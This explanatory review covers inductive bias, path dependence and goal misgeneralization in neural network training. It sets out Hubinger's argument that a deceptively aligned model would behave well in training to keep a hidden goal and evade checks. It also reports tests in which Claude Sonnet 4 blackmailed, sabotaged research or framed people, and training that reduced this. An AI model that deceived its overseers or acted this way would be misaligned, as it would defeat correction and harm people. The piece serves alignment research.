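Random sampling and gradient descent matched much less closely when Mingard and colleagues randomized 20% of the training labels. The functions that both methods found then accounted for 99.3% of the random samples but only 24.3% of the gradient descent runs. The researchers suggest that the two methods agree only when a few functions fill far more weight space than the rest.

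All the tasks had two possible answers, and the test sets had at most 100 examples. Doubling the size of the test set would require roughly squaring the number of runs. The test examples also resembled the training examples, so models with competing goals would give the same answers, and this method would count them as one function.

The ranking also depends on the initial weights. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) discusses meta-learning, which optimizes a network's initial weights so that it learns new tasks from little data. With different initial weights, the same architecture can have very different inductive biases. Fine-tuning starts from weights that earlier training produced, so even a fixed preference can come from earlier training, and a ranking based on random weights may not apply.

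### Common outcomes in evolution

Mingard and colleagues compare their result to a pattern in evolution called the "arrival of the frequent", in which the forms that many genotypes produce tend to appear first. Goldbach, Martin and Wagner (2026), in *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules*, studied how much this pattern helps predict where evolution ends. RNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical base, and it folds as some of them pair with each other. The researchers predicted the folded shape of all 17 million possible 12-base chains under each of the ten possible pairing rules. They assigned the shapes random fitnesses to create 200 fitness landscapes per rule, then simulated 1,000 adaptive walks on each.

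Under every rule, populations reached the highest peak more often when more genotypes produced its shape. But the number of genotypes was not enough to predict success. When about 1% of genotypes produced that shape, roughly 60% of populations reached the peak under the natural pairing rule, but only about 10% did under another rule. Lower peaks covered 3.8% of all genotypes under this second rule, compared with less than 1% under most rules, which caused many more populations to get stuck on them.

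The highest peak's share of all the genotypes on peaks was a better predictor. It had a correlation of 0.93 with the average success rate across the ten rules. If training is similar, the share of weight space that a goal fills is a good first guess at how often training will reach it, but it will mislead where runs tend to stop at another solution first. True traps seem to be rare in loss landscapes, but a run can also stop because nothing pushes it any further, as in Brown and Young's mazes.

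### Deceptive alignment if the path matters

Both methods of prediction appear in Hubinger's argument about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training in order to keep a different goal. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* assumes that training covers so many situations that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. In CoinRun, for example, the coin would no longer always be on the right. Three kinds of model would still earn full reward:

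- **Internally aligned:** the intended goal is built directly into the model.
- **Corrigibly aligned:** the model pursues whatever its knowledge of the world identifies as the intended goal, much as a duckling follows whatever it takes to be its mother.
- **Deceptively aligned:** the model has some other long-term goal, and does what the developers want for now because this will help it achieve that goal later.

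If path dependence is high, the outcome depends on how many changes each kind of model requires and how much each change improves performance. Hubinger describes the path as follows:

1. Early training gives the model rough proxies for the intended goal, such as running right, and some knowledge of the world.
2. Both improve together. Refining a proxy that already works in most situations brings less and less benefit, so the model probably learns how its own training works before its proxies are perfect.
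3. The model now knows more about the intended goal than its proxies reflect. Any change that connects this knowledge to its actions will increase its reward.
4. One such change replaces the proxies with a pointer to the intended goal, which gives a corrigibly aligned model. But the pointer has to be exactly right, and getting there may take many small corrections.
5. Another change turns the existing proxies into long-term goals. A model that wants as many coins as possible over the long term has a reason to do well in training now, and will use everything it knows to do so. Hubinger thinks this path is shorter and pays off sooner.
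6. After that, the model performs equally well whatever its long-term goal is, so training no longer has a reason to change the goal.

An internally aligned model would need perfect proxies before step 3. Hubinger considers this unlikely unless the intended goal is very simple, such as predicting text.

If this account is right, training history has an extreme effect on the final goal. The goal would be whichever proxy the model happened to have when it began to plan for the long term, and further training of the same kind would preserve it.

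### Deceptive alignment if the path does not matter

If path dependence is low, one can ignore these steps and compare the finished models. Hubinger assumes that all three kinds need about the same world knowledge and planning ability, so they differ mainly in how much information it takes to specify their goals. An internally aligned model has to contain the whole intended goal, and a corrigibly aligned one needs a reliable pointer to it. A deceptively aligned model can have any long-term goal, including a very simple one. A bias towards simplicity therefore favors deception, and does so more strongly as the intended goal becomes more complex.

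A bias towards speed would favor the other two kinds of model over a deceptively aligned one, which has to take the extra step of working out that good behavior serves its own goal. Hubinger doubts this bias will prevent deception, because the smallest networks that can fit a dataset often generalize worst. Developers therefore have good reason to build larger networks that can do more computation.

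Hubinger therefore expects deception by default in both cases. More training on behavior would not help, because all three kinds of model already behave the same way in training. If developers caught a model deceiving them and trained it to stop, it might only become more careful about when to reveal its goal.

### Objections and the dispute over counting

Estimates of the probability of deceptive alignment vary widely. Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* argues that deceptive alignment depends on four separate properties, including goal-directed behavior. In *a dialogue on deceptive alignment risks*, the skeptic puts the probability between 0.1% and 1%, and the advocate at 40%.

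The high path-dependence argument depends on whether the model acquires the intended goal before or after it understands its training. If it acquires the goal first, deception brings no extra reward, so training does not push towards it. Step 5 is also uncertain. Gradient descent makes small changes, so if caring slightly more about the future brings no extra reward, it has no gradient to follow towards a long-term goal.

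Critics of the simplicity argument point out that a deceptively aligned model must also know what the developers want, or it couldn't behave well in training. Hubinger answers that all three kinds of model have this knowledge as part of their understanding of the world. The deceptive model works out what to do with that knowledge while running, which takes time but doesn't make the model harder to specify. But a corrigibly aligned model can use the same knowledge, so the pointer it needs may add very little complexity.

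Hubinger also offers a simpler version of the argument that counts possibilities. There is only one intended goal and a few ways to point to it, but a model could deceive its developers in pursuit of almost any long-term goal. The objection is that similar reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalize. Of the 10³⁰ possible labelings in the digit experiment, more than half get between 47 and 53 of the 100 test images wrong, and only about one in 10²⁵ gets three or fewer wrong. If every labeling were equally likely, networks would do no better than guessing, but their error was below 2%.

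The number of goals matters less than how much weight space each one fills. If 1,000 unintended goals each fill a billionth of weight space and the intended goal fills one part in 100,000, the intended goal is ten times as likely as all the others combined.

This refutes the argument that only counts goals, but not the argument from simplicity. Mingard and colleagues describe evidence that simple functions tend to fill much more weight space than complex ones, so a simple unintended goal might fill more of it than a complicated intended one. Their experiment can't show whether it does, because it identifies functions by their answers on a familiar test, where an aligned model and a deceptive one would give the same answers.

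In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

### What fifty bits of steering can do

Hubinger measures the odds against a good outcome in bits, where n bits means a chance of about one in 2ⁿ. At 10 bits, about one training run in 1,024 would turn out well, so a developer who could recognize a good model might find one by repeating the training. At 10,000 bits, repetition would be hopeless, and the developer would have to change the training process fundamentally.

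A small change early in training may lead to a different end state even when repeating the training from new random starts almost never would. The commenter who tried a temporary penalty on large weights imagined that 99.9999999999999% of random starts lead to the same end state, which leaves a one in 10¹⁵ chance of any other outcome. Reaching a particular outcome that rare takes about 50 bits of steering (log₂(10¹⁵) ≈ 49.8), which the commenter thought a simple early change could easily supply.

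A short calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, drawn independently from a normal distribution, and a developer raises every one by a quarter of a standard deviation. No single weight would look unusual. But the average of 1,000 random weights has a standard deviation about 32 (√1,000) times smaller than that of a single weight, so the developer has moved the average by 7.9 of its own standard deviations. Random draws would produce an average that high only about once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

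Agreement across seeds shows only that ordinary random variation rarely changes the outcome. A small, consistent change to training can still produce a network that no realistic number of seeds would. The CoinRun agents behaved alike across seeds, but moving the coin in a few training levels changed what most of them pursued. However, this change also gave the coin a slight advantage in reward.

The calculation doesn't show that a nudge will lead to the goal a developer wants. Fifty bits of movement in an arbitrary direction may have no effect on a model's goals, and the developer still has to find the right direction.

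### Checks, interventions and laboratories

If a model's broad character persists through training, developers can check it halfway and expect the result to hold at the end. Hebbar and Hubinger note that early checks would be especially useful with methods that work only on simpler models. Hubinger adds that a model with imperfect proxies is not yet trying to hide anything, so developers could find and correct bad proxies at that stage. With low path dependence, a reassuring result from an early check may not hold for the finished model.

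Runs that agree with each other halfway through training could still all go through the same sudden change near the end, which would make every halfway check wrong in the same way. Developers would have to repeat the check at several checkpoints to find out how long it stays valid.

Checking behavior alone can also miss differences that appear only in the next stage of training. Lu and colleagues' models, for example, refused harmful requests equally often until they were trained further. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives another reason to look inside models. Recent models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their outputs may reveal less about why they act as they do.

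High path dependence makes early interventions more promising, provided that their effects are more than superficial. Hebbar and Hubinger warn that training against bad behavior midway might add only shallow patches that later training erases. Early interventions may still work when results vary little across seeds, because a small intervention can change a network substantially. Developers could test an early intervention by applying it to half of the copies of a checkpoint and then giving all the copies the same remaining training.

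Path dependence also affects how far one laboratory can rely on another's results. If small details matter, two laboratories that follow nearly the same recipe could produce models with different goals, and they would have to copy a successful safety method exactly. Deviations from the method would be easier to notice if they also damaged the model's abilities. If details matter little, similar recipes should produce similar goals, so one laboratory's success could benefit the others, but they could also all fail in the same way.

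Developers may have some control over how much training history affects an agent's final goals. Commenters on Hebbar and Hubinger's post suggested that path dependence probably varies between training processes, so developers could choose a process partly for how path-dependent it is.

### Steering the path

One way to influence the final goal is to teach a model principles that it will apply where later training gives no clear guidance. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to do this with Anthropic's older Claude models. The tests put a model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its assigned goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of extra training.

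| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with reasoning about ethics and values | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of good behavior had little effect unless they included good reasons. The advice data worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas with 1/28 as many tokens, although the model in that data was advising a user and not facing a dilemma itself. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that rewriting, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

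On a separate, broader assessment, the model trained on advice also misbehaved less than the models trained on dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases similar to a test can hide misalignment from the test without removing much of it.

In another experiment, the researchers started from a model that had only been pretrained. They trained it on documents about the constitution and stories in which AIs behave well, then taught it to hold conversations. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The researchers believe that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which supports this explanation.

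The experiment compared models trained with and without the extra documents, so it shows that the content mattered but not that it had to come early in training. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, but this was a fairly easy test of persistence, because reinforcement learning also improved the models that had not seen the documents. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, which covers a different set of alignment methods, acknowledges that the researchers did not test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

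Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, in which direct training on dilemmas also failed to carry over to the broader assessment. Developers can sometimes steer a model's character, but they must still experiment to learn which training will generalize.

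### Removing the tie

The other remedy is to train on situations where the competing goals lead to different rewards, so that the agent's final goal depends less on inductive bias and training history. When such situations are rare, pursuing the wrong goal barely lowers average reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore replace average reward with regret, the gap between an agent's reward in a level and the highest reward possible there. In their approach, called minimax regret, an adversary picks the levels with the most regret and the agent trains to reduce it.

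For example, if 1% of levels distinguish the true goal from a proxy and the maximum reward is 1, an agent that pursues the proxy loses at most 0.01 reward on average. But the adversary can choose distinguishing levels every time, which can raise the loss to 1.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this is enough to prevent goal misgeneralization if training succeeds. In their setting, the agent can see the whole level, so an ideal agent has zero regret in every level. An agent within ε of that ideal has regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore on average over any mixture of levels. The proof makes no assumption about the agent's earlier training or inductive bias.

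The researchers tested the idea in three maze games. In one, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. In another, the cheese was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests, and most training levels had so few keys that collecting all of them was worthwhile. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in 10.

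Ordinary training on random levels needed about 10% distinguishing levels to produce the right goal in the corner and key games, and about 1% in the dish game. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. The strongest combination succeeded in all three games at every share tested, down to one level in 100,000. It used an adversary that could also edit levels, and it calculated the highest possible reward exactly, which is rarely possible outside simple games.

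With a more realistic estimate of regret, the same adversary did worse than ordinary training in the key game. The estimate used the agent's best score so far in a level in place of the highest possible score. Agents seldom scored well by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimate understated regret there, and the adversary overlooked these levels, which mattered most. The regret-based methods also could not help when there were no distinguishing levels, unless the adversary could create some through its edits.

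Minimax regret therefore works only if the adversary can reach situations that distinguish the goals and the reward is reliable in those situations. Deceptive alignment breaks the first requirement, because a deceptively aligned model would behave well in every situation it recognized as training, and the adversary would find almost no regret there. The situations that distinguish the model's goal from the intended one are those in which it believes that training is over.
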